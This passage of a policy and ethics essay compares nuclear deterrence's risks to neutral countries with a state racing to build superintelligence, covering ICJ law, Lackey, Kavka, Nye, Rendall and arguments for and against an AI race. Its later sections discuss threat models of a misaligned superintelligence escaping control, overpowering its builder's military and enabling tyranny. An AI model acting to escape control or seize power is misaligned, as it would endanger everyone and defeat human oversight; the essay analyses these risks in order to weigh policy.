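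Two further rules can defeat the plea even if A meets all these conditions. First, A cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes it, as some rules of war do, though the general duty to prevent harm probably does not. Second, A cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, which the commentary takes to mean a substantial contribution. This rule could bar the plea if A started the race or turned down a reasonable offer to slow it, but might not if B started the race and A merely failed to stop it.

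Even if the plea succeeds, under Article 27 A must obey the original duty again once the emergency ends and may still owe compensation, though no sum of money could repair the extinction of C.

### When a state's survival is at stake

The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons might help A more. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever allows a state to use or threaten to use them. The judges answered that doing so would generally violate the laws of war. But they could not decide whether it would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

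A could argue that if the law does not clearly forbid even nuclear weapons in such a case, it can hardly forbid building an AI. The comparison has some force, because using a nuclear weapon kills people on purpose and racing does not. But the Court limited what even a threatened state may do. It left open whether the law forbids nuclear weapons in such a case, but it insisted that self-defence must always be necessary and proportionate, and that states must take the environment into account when judging what is proportionate.

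A would first have to show that it was acting in self-defence. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and B has attacked nobody. The law on using force before an attack extends this right a little, but hardly far enough to cover a rival's research programme. A would probably reply that it needs no right of self-defence because it is building something, not using force, but then it could not rely on the self-defence exception either.

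Like the Marshallese, C is not the attacker. The Commission's commentary on state responsibility leaves open how a state's self-defence affects its duties to third countries, and the Court confirmed in its 1996 opinion that the law of neutrality applies whatever weapons a state uses.

### Would C win?

C would have a strong argument that A owed it care, and A's defences are weak. C would still probably lose.

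Proving the risk would be the least serious of C's problems. In 1973 Australia obtained an interim order because the evidence did not rule out irreparable damage, and human extinction is the clearest possible case of irreparable damage. The Court has since become stricter and now requires a real and imminent risk. In a full trial, C would also have to show that A had taken too little care, and A could call respectable experts who think the danger is negligible. A would probably withhold much of the evidence about its own system as secret.

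Causation is harder to establish. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and then whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough. Disaster from a misaligned AI would be foreseeable, since so many people have warned of it. But A would argue that B was about to build the same thing, so C would have faced the same danger anyway. Under the climate opinion, A cannot use this argument to excuse its own carelessness, but to get compensation C must still show that the carelessness caused a particular loss.

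Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that autonomous systems also change how the law can assign responsibility, because a machine may cause harm without human direction. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have given too little attention to who should pay for cross-border AI harm. These gaps matter for ordinary accidents, but if a loss of control killed everyone, nobody could pay or collect compensation. C's only useful remedy would therefore be one that stopped A in time.

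C would need a court that could order A to stop, and it probably could not find one. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's authority in 1985, and China has none in force. A racing state could still agree to a particular case or accept the Court's authority through a treaty, but it might then refuse to cooperate if it thought its defence was at stake, as France did. France stayed away from the hearings, ignored the interim order and withdrew from the treaty that Australia had used to sue it. The Court confirmed only in 2001 that its interim orders are binding. But if A refused to obey the final judgment, C would have to ask the Security Council to enforce it, where both the United States and China have a veto.

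C could do what Vanuatu did and ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion. A majority of states could send the question to the Court without A's agreement. The opinion would not bind A, but it could establish whether A had to assess the danger, warn others and listen to them before it went ahead. The Court took more than two years to answer the General Assembly's request on climate change, and B could finish its superintelligence in that time.

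## Nuclear deterrence and the countries without the bomb

The 1963 treaty moved most nuclear tests underground, but the nuclear powers that signed it kept their weapons for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The weapons harm nobody as long as deterrence works, but if it fails, people will die in countries that had no part in the quarrel. Some states have protected themselves this way for more than seventy years, at a risk to the rest of the world.

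### Why deterrence needs some danger

A threat deters only if the enemy thinks it might come true. Nuclear threats are hard to make believable, because a president who retaliated could get his own country destroyed. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can deter its enemy by convincing it that a crisis could escalate beyond anyone's control, even if the enemy doubts that the state would choose nuclear war.

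Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, calls the resulting difficulty the usability paradox. Weapons that nobody could imagine using would deter nobody, but the easier they are to use, the likelier it is that somebody will use them. Nye, who ran policy on the spread of nuclear weapons under President Carter, thinks a small chance of use is enough. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, yet even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy. (Kennedy reportedly put the odds of some kind of war at between one in three and one in two.)

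So a nuclear power can reduce the danger, but it can't remove it completely without losing the protection. Its rival faces the same danger and gets similar protection from its own weapons. Kenya and Brazil also face the danger but have no nuclear weapons.

### Famine in countries nobody bombed

In a nuclear war, burning cities could send black smoke into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The smoke would block sunlight for years, leaving the ground colder and drier, and harvests would fail around the world. Scientists call this nuclear winter. According to *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026), a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and about 6 billion people would then die of famine.

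That figure depends on the assumptions that international trade in food stops and that people waste no food, finish their stores within months, eat half their livestock in the first year, and eat half the crops they used to feed to animals. It also depends on the assumption that each country gives as many people as it can the minimum food they need to stay active, while everyone else starves.

Most of the deaths would occur in countries that neither side had attacked. The scenario includes strikes on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, which together have a little over 2 billion people. Even if all of them starved, nearly 4 billion of the deaths would be elsewhere. The explosions themselves would kill about 360 million people. A smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, could still threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine.

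Robock and colleagues think such estimates are probably too low, because they leave out fallout and the loss of fertilizer, seeds and transport. But the estimates could be much too high, since nobody knows how much smoke there would be. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which reviewed the research without doing any new modelling, found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests. According to the report, a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. The report's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while the estimate of 6 billion deaths is based on a scenario with 4,400.

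Scientists also disagree about how high the smoke would rise. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their interests, though he grants that many of the uncertainties are real.

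The figure of 6 billion is therefore better read as a bad case than as a forecast. It still matters a great deal for proportionality, because even a one-in-ten chance that a large war would cause such a famine would mean 600 million expected famine deaths, more than the explosions would cause.

The US government does not make this calculation. Robock and colleagues point out that the Pentagon agency that models nuclear war counts the blast and some of the fallout, but not the effects on the climate. A government cannot know whether its policy is proportionate if it leaves out what may be most of the deaths. This is true even if some strategists are right that too much attention to climate effects would weaken deterrence, by suggesting that the United States might hold back to avoid them.

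### Fifteen to one

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, begins with a calculation he had published three years earlier. It compares the most likely kind of nuclear war if the United States kept its nuclear weapons, a two-sided war, with the most likely kind if it gave them up, a one-sided Soviet attack. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

If the goal is to save lives, deterrence is the better policy only if it makes nuclear war less than one-fifteenth as likely as it would be under disarmament. For example, if a disarmed United States would face a 15% chance of attack over some period, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1% over the same period. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that effective.

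The philosophers Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka both replied in 1983. Hardin compared disarming alone with disarmament by both sides, an option that Lackey's two-way comparison leaves out. Kavka doubted the case for disarming alone. One reason for doubt is that the ratio of fifteen to one covers only how bad each war would be, while the conclusion depends just as much on how likely each war is. No superpower has ever disarmed alone, so there is no example to show how likely an attack would then be. If the chance of an attack on a disarmed United States were 30%, and deterrence kept the chance of a two-sided war at 1%, the same calculation would favour deterrence.

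The calculation also counts only deaths, so it would show no loss if the Soviet Union got its way through nuclear blackmail without firing a missile. Lackey acknowledged this worry and discussed it elsewhere, but he considered lives saved and lost the primary effects.

### When is a risk fair?

In 1985 Lackey moved on from totals and asked whether deterrence might be an unfair risk to impose even if it saved lives overall. This question matters more to neutral countries. He drew on three writers who had tried to explain when one person may put another in danger.

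The philosopher Robert Nozick thought it could be acceptable to risk crossing someone's boundaries if you compensate them. A factory might be allowed to run a dangerous process if it pays for whatever it damages. Nuclear powers have no such arrangement with neutral countries, and after a nuclear winter there might be no government able to pay and no one left to receive the money. The Marshall Islanders' tribunal could not pay even for the damage to four atolls.

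George Fletcher, a legal scholar, thought a risk was fair if people imposed it on each other, as drivers do. A family living under a flight path does not endanger the pilots, so if a plane falls on their house, the pilot owes them for the damage. Countries without nuclear weapons are like that family. Lackey counted five states that practised deterrence in 1985 (China, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France), which together had 33% of the world's people. The other two-thirds could not impose the same risk in return, and Lackey added that the nuclear powers were making every effort to ensure they never could.

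Since 1985 India, Pakistan and North Korea have built arsenals, and nearly half of humanity now lives in a nuclear-armed state. By Fletcher's test of mutual risk, this has made deterrence fairer, and deterrence would be perfectly fair if every country had the bomb. Lackey came close to accepting this. He had argued in an earlier essay that refusing to share nuclear weapons breaks Immanuel Kant's rule that you should act only on principles everyone could follow. But a world with 190 nuclear powers would be far more dangerous for everyone, including the newly armed countries, so fairness between states is not enough if the risk itself is too large.

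Charles Fried, another legal scholar, proposed a theory that can account for the size of a risk. He imagined a common pool of risk. People who live together accept some danger from one another, and each may draw on the pool for serious enough purposes. An ambulance driver may draw more than a joyrider. Deterrence has a serious purpose, so the question is how much risk the nuclear powers draw from the pool and what they contribute to it.

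Lackey measured the risk by comparing deterrence with driving. Suppose a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, so that they would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Deterrence would be no worse than driving only if it could last 10,000 years without a catastrophe, and Lackey did not think anyone could honestly believe that. If the resulting famine killed 2 billion outsiders, deterrence would have to last 100,000 years without a catastrophe.

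Lackey considered whether the United States had contributed to the world's safety by not starting a preventive war. American leaders had thought about attacking the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954, and China in 1964. He dismissed the claim that their restraint counted as a contribution as "frivolous", comparing it to giving a driver special credit for staying sober.

A defender of deterrence might answer that drivers are certain to kill people every year, while a nuclear war may never happen. Lackey replies with the example of a sadistic dictator who holds a hundred people prisoner. He could draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or draw one of a hundred numbers and execute everyone if it is 54. Each prisoner has a 1% chance of dying either way, and so has little reason to prefer one method to the other. Similarly, a policy with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of killing a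 billion people in neutral countries is as dangerous to each of them as a policy of killing 100,000 of them at random every year, which no government would dare to defend in public.

### Threatening an evil in order to prevent it

Driving and factories endanger people as a side effect. Nuclear threats are supposed to make nuclear war less likely, which gives their defenders an argument that defenders of driving and factories don't have.

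In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka imagines a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N cannot safely bluff, because spies might discover the bluff. N also knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people, some of them in other countries, and might even destroy the human race. Kavka asks whether N may still sincerely intend to retaliate.

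Most moral philosophers have assumed that if an act is wrong, it is wrong to intend it. Kavka thinks N's case is an exception. Usually an intention matters because it leads to the act. N's intention also affects what its enemy does, and if it works, the occasion for the act never arises. Kavka argues that N should form the intention if doing so is probably the only way to prevent a terrible injustice, is very likely to succeed, and involves only a small risk of doing something evil. (There is a catch. Kavka thinks a leader who was both rational and good could not form the intention, because he would see that he should never act on it.)

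If Kavka is right, deterrence is not wrong simply because it involves a wicked threat. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects that objection, although he opposes nuclear deterrence. Some critics had worried that deterrence corrupts the people who run it. McMahan thinks the people to worry about are those who would suffer if it failed. For a neutral country, what matters is the small risk that N should accept according to Kavka's argument, and N would be accepting it on other people's behalf.

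Kavka's argument would not help State A in an AI race. A nuclear missile protects its owner without being launched, but State A would have to switch on its superintelligence to get the protection it wanted. It would therefore be running the risk rather than only threatening to.

Walzer also reluctantly defended deterrence. He thought that nuclear weapons had turned supreme emergency, his exception for a threat both imminent and monstrous, into a permanent condition. He argued that threatening to massacre civilians is wrong, but that states may make the threat while they have no other way to live beside a rival with the same weapons, and that they must look for a way out. This stretches his own idea a long way. Britain could no longer plead emergency once it had other ways of winning, but if the emergency is permanent, leaders can go on pleading it for as long as they fail to find an alternative.

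### Nye's conditions and Rohlfing's answer

Nye accepts deterrence only on conditions, which he first set out in a 1986 book and restated in 2023. He takes them from just-war theory and puts them as five maxims:

- Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
- Minimize harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
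- Try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

In practice, this means better communication with rivals, arms control, stronger conventional forces and efforts to stop the spread of the bomb. For example, Nye would protect South Korea by keeping American troops there rather than returning small nuclear weapons to the peninsula. He considers abolition a worthy goal but does not expect it soon. He also warns that a country that disarmed alone might embolden an aggressor and end up conquered and destroyed.

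Rohlfing works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tries to reduce nuclear dangers. In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, she says she thinks these maxims are excellent but that no nuclear power can follow them. To make a threat believable, she argues, a state must choose targets, train crews, rehearse launches and keep weapons ready to fire, which is how armed forces treat normal weapons. Officials reject many of the steps that would make war less likely, such as deep cuts or a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because those steps would weaken the threat. Using the weapons can't spare the innocent, because of their fires and fallout and the risk of escalation. She also doubts that self-defence remains a just cause if it could bring down countries that were not fighting.

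Rohlfing overstates the case when she suggests that deterrence prevents almost any serious reduction in nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile fell from about 50,000 warheads at its Cold War peak to about 13,000 when she and Nye wrote, and the nuclear powers relied on deterrence throughout. But recent events support her view. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the nuclear powers are modernizing or enlarging their arsenals.

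She is most convincing about countries outside the fighting. Nye's third maxim covers their people, who are innocent, but he writes little in his essay about what a nuclear war would do to them. None of the ten practical steps he recommends would give these countries a say.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, tries to defend nuclear deterrence by adding stricter rules. He would have the United States target an enemy's forces and leaders but never its population, use conventional weapons against any target they could destroy, and work in good faith for disarmament. Smaller explosions away from cities would start fewer fires, so his rules could also reduce the danger to neutral countries. But that benefit depends on the war staying limited, which Rohlfing doubts, and Nye fears that small, accurate weapons may seem too usable. Sagan himself is uneasy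 about the element of chance in Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance".

### Passing the danger on

Lackey's two-thirds of humanity could at least protest. People who are not yet born cannot, and there may be many more of them.

Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, argues that nuclear deterrence can protect earlier generations at the expense of later ones, even if its defenders are right that it makes war between great powers very unlikely. If they are right, deterrence makes us safer, and perhaps our grandchildren too. But unless the risk keeps falling, a war will almost certainly happen eventually, and every generation after it will suffer the consequences.

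A constant yearly risk of war, p, builds up in the same way as the risk from a series of dangerous AI systems, reaching 1 − (1 − p)^n after n years. Rendall thinks 1% a year is not an outlandish estimate for the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of at least one war passes 50% after 69 years. The table also gives the result for a yearly risk of 0.1%.

| Years from now | War has happened, at 1% a year | War has happened, at 0.1% a year |
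|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

In the more hopeful column, the chance of nuclear war over the next 25 years is 2.5%. A young adult today might gladly accept that risk if it spared her another world war. But someone born 500 years from now has a 39% chance of being born after a nuclear war, and she gains little from peace today. Nye argued that it matters a great deal whether the pistol in a game of Russian roulette has six chambers or a hundred. Rendall replies that this is true only for someone who plays a few times.

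Nye objects that nuclear risk does not work like a series of coin tosses, because what happens in one year changes the odds for the next. After the terror of the Cuban crisis, both sides were more careful, so war was less likely in 1963 than it had been in 1962. The right choices could keep lowering the risk. He cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the risk is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of what it was the year before, the total for all time is only about 5%, since

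0.01 + 0.008 + 0.0064 + ... = 0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

This is a good answer to the claim that nuclear war is mathematically inevitable, but it works only if governments keep cutting the annual risk by a fifth every year, forever. If they got it down to 0.1% in about a decade and then could do no better, the cumulative risk would still pass 50% in around 660 years. There is little sign of such steady progress in 2026.

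Nye thinks we owe our descendants roughly the same access to life and liberty that we have, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. Rohlfing answers that nobody is asking for a world without risk, only for one in which a failure of the security system cannot bring down civilization.

McMahan goes further in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. He compares nuclear war with what Western governments most feared in the 1980s, domination by the Soviet Union. He argues that nuclear war would be worse for nearly everyone alive, and far worse for future people, because it matters much more that later generations exist than that they live free of Soviet rule. A policy that lowers the chance of the greater evil can therefore be better even if it raises the chance of the lesser one by a similar amount. If giving up nuclear weapons would cut the chance of nuclear war from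 10% to 4% and raise the chance of Soviet domination from 2% to 8%, then on McMahan's view the United States should give them up. He claims only that giving them up would be better than the deterrence of his day, and leaves open whether keeping a very small arsenal would be better still.

The argument depends on the size of those changes. McMahan concedes that if deterrence made nuclear war very unlikely, disarming could reduce that risk only slightly but could greatly increase the risk of domination. If disarming cut the risk of nuclear war only from 1% to 0.5% and still raised the risk of domination to 8%, the case for it would be much weaker. His point about future generations is also strongest if nuclear war would end humanity, but some people survive even in the scenario with 6 billion deaths. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, so his comparison fits State A's choice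 between B's rule and the risk of extinction even better than it fitted the Cold War.

Rendall thinks the United States and Russia should ideally give up all their nuclear weapons, but he is warier than McMahan of trying. He points out that states that disarmed could rearm in a later crisis, and that a botched attempt could make a catastrophic war more likely. He would have each country keep about 200 warheads. He also argues that if war must come eventually, a smaller one sooner is better than an unlimited one later, because the people who enjoyed the protection would bear more of the harm. Few voters are likely to choose the earlier war for themselves.

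### The 2017 treaty

In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to develop, test, stockpile or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten to use them, which rules out deterrence. The countries adopted it even though the International Court of Justice had been unable to decide in 1996 whether a state could lawfully use such weapons to survive. According to Ross, the prospect of a nuclear winter was an important reason for signing.

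About 100 countries, a majority of the world's states, have joined the treaty, though some have signed without ratifying. No nuclear power has joined, so the treaty doesn't bind any of them. Many countries without the bomb have also stayed out, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. So not every non-nuclear country objects to deterrence.

If the countries without the bomb ever consented to the existing arsenals, they did so on a condition that the nuclear powers have not met. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost all of these countries promised not to build the bomb. The nuclear powers can point to that promise, which looks a little like consent. But in return they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Sagan observes that American leaders have not always kept this promise, and in May 2026 the conference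 that reviews the treaty failed to reach agreement for the third time running.

The members of the 2017 treaty began their first review conference in New York on 30 November 2026. At the opening, UN secretary-general António Guterres told them that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the conference ended with a joint declaration. The members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The countries that carried out most of the tests are not members and have no duty under the treaty to contribute.

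The treaty's scientific advisers have had more success. Their work helped persuade the General Assembly in December 2024 to set up a panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027, and its study will be the UN's first of this kind in 35 years. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that endangers its neighbours should assess the risk and tell them about it, but in this case the neighbours had to ask for the assessment themselves.

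### Protection nobody asked for

Neutral countries may have gained something from deterrence. Nye argues that it contributed to the longest period without war between great powers since the modern system of states began about four centuries ago. Such wars are terrible for outsiders too, as when Germany invaded neutral Norway in 1940. A country that trades with both sides also has an interest in peace between them.

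It is hard to say how much countries without the bomb have gained from nuclear deterrence. Nobody knows whether there would have been a third world war without nuclear weapons, and even with them, the great powers fought each other's allies in Korea, Vietnam and Angola during the Cold War. Being saved from Soviet domination was also worth less to many people than it was to Americans. McMahan asks whether you would rather have been a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported. He suggests that for many people, life in a world run by Moscow might have been no worse than the life they already had.

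Even if the countries without the bomb did benefit from deterrence, an example from Nozick suggests that they may owe nothing for it. Your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, one day each. You never asked for it, but you have sometimes enjoyed the music. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, since people can't put you in their debt by doing you favours you never agreed to. It would be even stranger if providing the music entitled them to store explosives under your house.

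Unrequested benefits do sometimes justify a risk. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient who will die without it, because the patient can't answer and the surgeon acts for his sake. Neutral governments, however, can speak for their people. If they were asked and said yes, the benefit would count for a great deal. The allies that rely on American protection have in effect said yes, but most other countries without nuclear weapons have plainly said no by voting for a treaty against nuclear deterrence. Similarly, State A could tell Country C that it would be better off in a world led by A than in one led by B. A might be right, but C could still refuse, and A shouldn't treat C's silence as acceptance if it never asked.

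Even a neutral country that was grateful for the long peace could object to the size of the arsenals. If Rendall is right that the United States and Russia could deter each other with about 200 warheads apiece, most of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons fail the test of necessity, because they add to the danger for everyone else without making their owners safer. Cuts on that scale would make the worst famines much less likely, but neutral countries would still be in danger, since a war fought with a few hundred weapons could starve more than a billion people.

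## The American case for reaching superintelligence first

Some Americans argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Nuclear powers defend their arsenals by pointing to rivals who already have the bomb, but nobody has superintelligence yet. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence might follow soon after.

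This was the commission's top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Private investors have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a plan for AI data centres that Donald Trump endorsed the day after he took office in January 2025. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*, whose stated aim is "global AI dominance".

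### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a series of essays in June 2024. It depends on four claims:

- Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage.
- An authoritarian government would use that advantage to dominate everyone else, perhaps forever.
- China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
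- A country with a lead can slow down near the end and make its system safe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't". It also quotes an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the position the United States held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

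An authoritarian government that could watch everybody and manipulate anybody might never fall. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear of authoritarian rule reasonable.

Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could address the danger of misalignment by using part of that lead to do extra alignment work while AI was improving fastest. It could then negotiate from strength and set up an international safety regime.

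If all four claims are true, this is a powerful argument, and even a bystander country such as C should want the United States to win. American restraint would not spare C's people the danger, because China would build superintelligence anyway. They would then face a system built by a government that had perhaps been less careful, and if that government kept control of it, they might have to live under its rule.

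But the argument needs all of its claims to be true. If China would stop when the United States stopped, the United States would be creating the danger it says it is guarding against. If a lead does not give enough time for safety work, winning protects C from Chinese rule but not from the AI.

### How decisive would the advantage be?

Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if military power jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. The winner would also need a way around nuclear deterrence, or its rival could still threaten to destroy its cities.

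James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that anyone will find one. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a China with superintelligence could not simply dictate terms to the United States, which has thousands of warheads. (It might still be able to dictate terms to C, which has none.)

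One reply, which Rendall and colleagues take from Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, is that a superintelligence would have powers people once attributed to gods. Guessing whether it could defeat a nuclear arsenal would then be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence in decoys, but it also weakens the case for racing, because a government that cannot imagine what its own system might do has little reason to think it can control that system.

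### Preparing for a war nobody has started

Walzer's rule against preventive war would forbid an attack on China over its AI research, but a state may prepare to defend itself long before anyone attacks.

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, ask how a state may prepare for war ethically. They focus on weapons that use AI to help find and select targets, a much smaller matter than superintelligence. In their view, a state may keep an army and develop such weapons to protect people's basic rights from violent attack, but it must test the weapons rigorously before using them and avoid frightening other states into deploying theirs untested.

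AI weapons are hard to test because they can fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and operators often cannot tell why a system recommends what it does. Regan and Davidovic therefore want armies to introduce these weapons gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors, test them again in each new setting, and check whether a human would do the job better. They concede that nobody can test every situation, and that it may be necessary to accept some failures as long as the weapon fails "gracefully", without doing harm. A state building a superintelligence would have to be far stricter, because it might have no chance to recover if the system escaped.

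The United States is doing badly on the duty not to frighten its rivals. Regan and Davidovic advise states not to boast of a decisive advantage or announce an arms race. Trump's slogan in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A supporter of racing could answer that American data centres would worry Beijing whatever American leaders said. That is probably true, but it makes the other measures Regan and Davidovic suggest more important. States could tell each other how they test their systems and how they shut them down when something goes wrong. Sharing this information is risky because it may help an adversary build a better weapon, but withholding it may leave the adversary with an unsafe one.

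Whether fear of future domination is a just cause depends on what the state does about it. Such fear seems a good reason to guard AI laboratories against theft, protect nuclear forces and keep up with Chinese research, since the burdens of those precautions fall mostly on the United States itself. It is a much weaker reason to endanger people in C, who have threatened no one, and it is no reason at all to seek "global AI dominance". Beijing would see in Amodei's "eternal 1991" much the same future that Aschenbrenner feared.

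Supporters of racing usually answer that a democracy would use the power better. It probably would, and C might well prefer an American victory for that reason. But this only gives C a reason to prefer one winner over the other, and C would first want to know whether there has to be a race.

### Is China racing?

People who say China will build superintelligence anyway are claiming that it can, that it is trying to, and that it would continue if the United States held back. The evidence for each claim is very different.

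China is probably able to build superintelligence. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Theft could help China stay close. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the same collection as Fearon that the leading companies are nowhere near ready to keep out skilled government hackers.

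There is much less evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy and tight control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China does not obviously talk or act as though it wants to beat the United States to it. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some of them no doubt believe what they say, but they also benefit if the government sees AI as a contest it must win.

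The idea is older than the current AI boom. *Imaginaries of omniscience* criticizes an earlier American commission, which previewed its report on AI and national security in 2021. The commission treated a race with China as unavoidable and never considered leaving some military AI unbuilt, so it too skipped the necessity test.

Still, none of this proves that China isn't racing. A secret programme would leave few public traces. China could also race without a Manhattan Project, since the United States has none and its companies lead the world. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control. His statement is mild evidence of caution, but leaders often say such things at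 summits.

Nobody knows whether China would keep pursuing superintelligence if the United States held back, because the United States has not tried it. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could start one by convincing Beijing that it has no choice but to compete. And if China is mostly following the American companies, by learning from their published work and perhaps stealing the rest, then faster American progress speeds up China too.

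The American government has not always acted as though it believed the argument for racing. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The 2025 Action Plan also endorsed open-weight models, which anyone can download, including people in China. A state that expected the loser of the race to be at the winner's mercy would be unlikely to do either. Amodei is more consistent, since he wants to keep the export controls.

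China is probably capable of following the United States closely, but there is little evidence that it is determined to reach superintelligence. The Manhattan Project scientists had better reason to fear Germany, and even then the German programme turned out never to have got very far.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman challenge the argument using its own premises. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments understand this, then ask what would follow.

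If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong motive to attack the project before it succeeded, so a race meant to prevent war could cause one.

The same assumption makes losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would probably also be harder to control. The advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up. At that speed, the old safety methods may stop working before anyone has developed new ones, and a race adds pressure to skip safety work.

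An American superintelligence would also be a problem at home, because whoever controlled it would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the army. Katzke and Futerman think that a successful project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. A single corrupt official or a successful coup could be enough to do this, and because a race has to be quick and secret, the public might not find out until it was too late to stop it.

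This last objection damages Aschenbrenner's argument the most. He wanted the United States to win because he feared permanent tyranny, and an American monopoly could produce one too. A supporter of racing could reply that a country with elections and a free press is still a safer choice than one with neither. But the longer the monopoly lasted, the harder it would be to predict the country's future institutions from its present ones.

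In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race would shorten the time available for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and make public debate harder by encouraging secrecy. They also doubted that a lead would last, because spies could steal the results. In their 2026 article on the AI race, written with Rendall, they add that Aschenbrenner never made clear how a lead would produce a safety regime. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses.

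The best reply to all these objections is that they show only that racing is dangerous, which Aschenbrenner knew. If China will race whatever the United States does, most of those dangers will exist either way, and the United States can only choose whether to be ahead of China or behind it when facing them.

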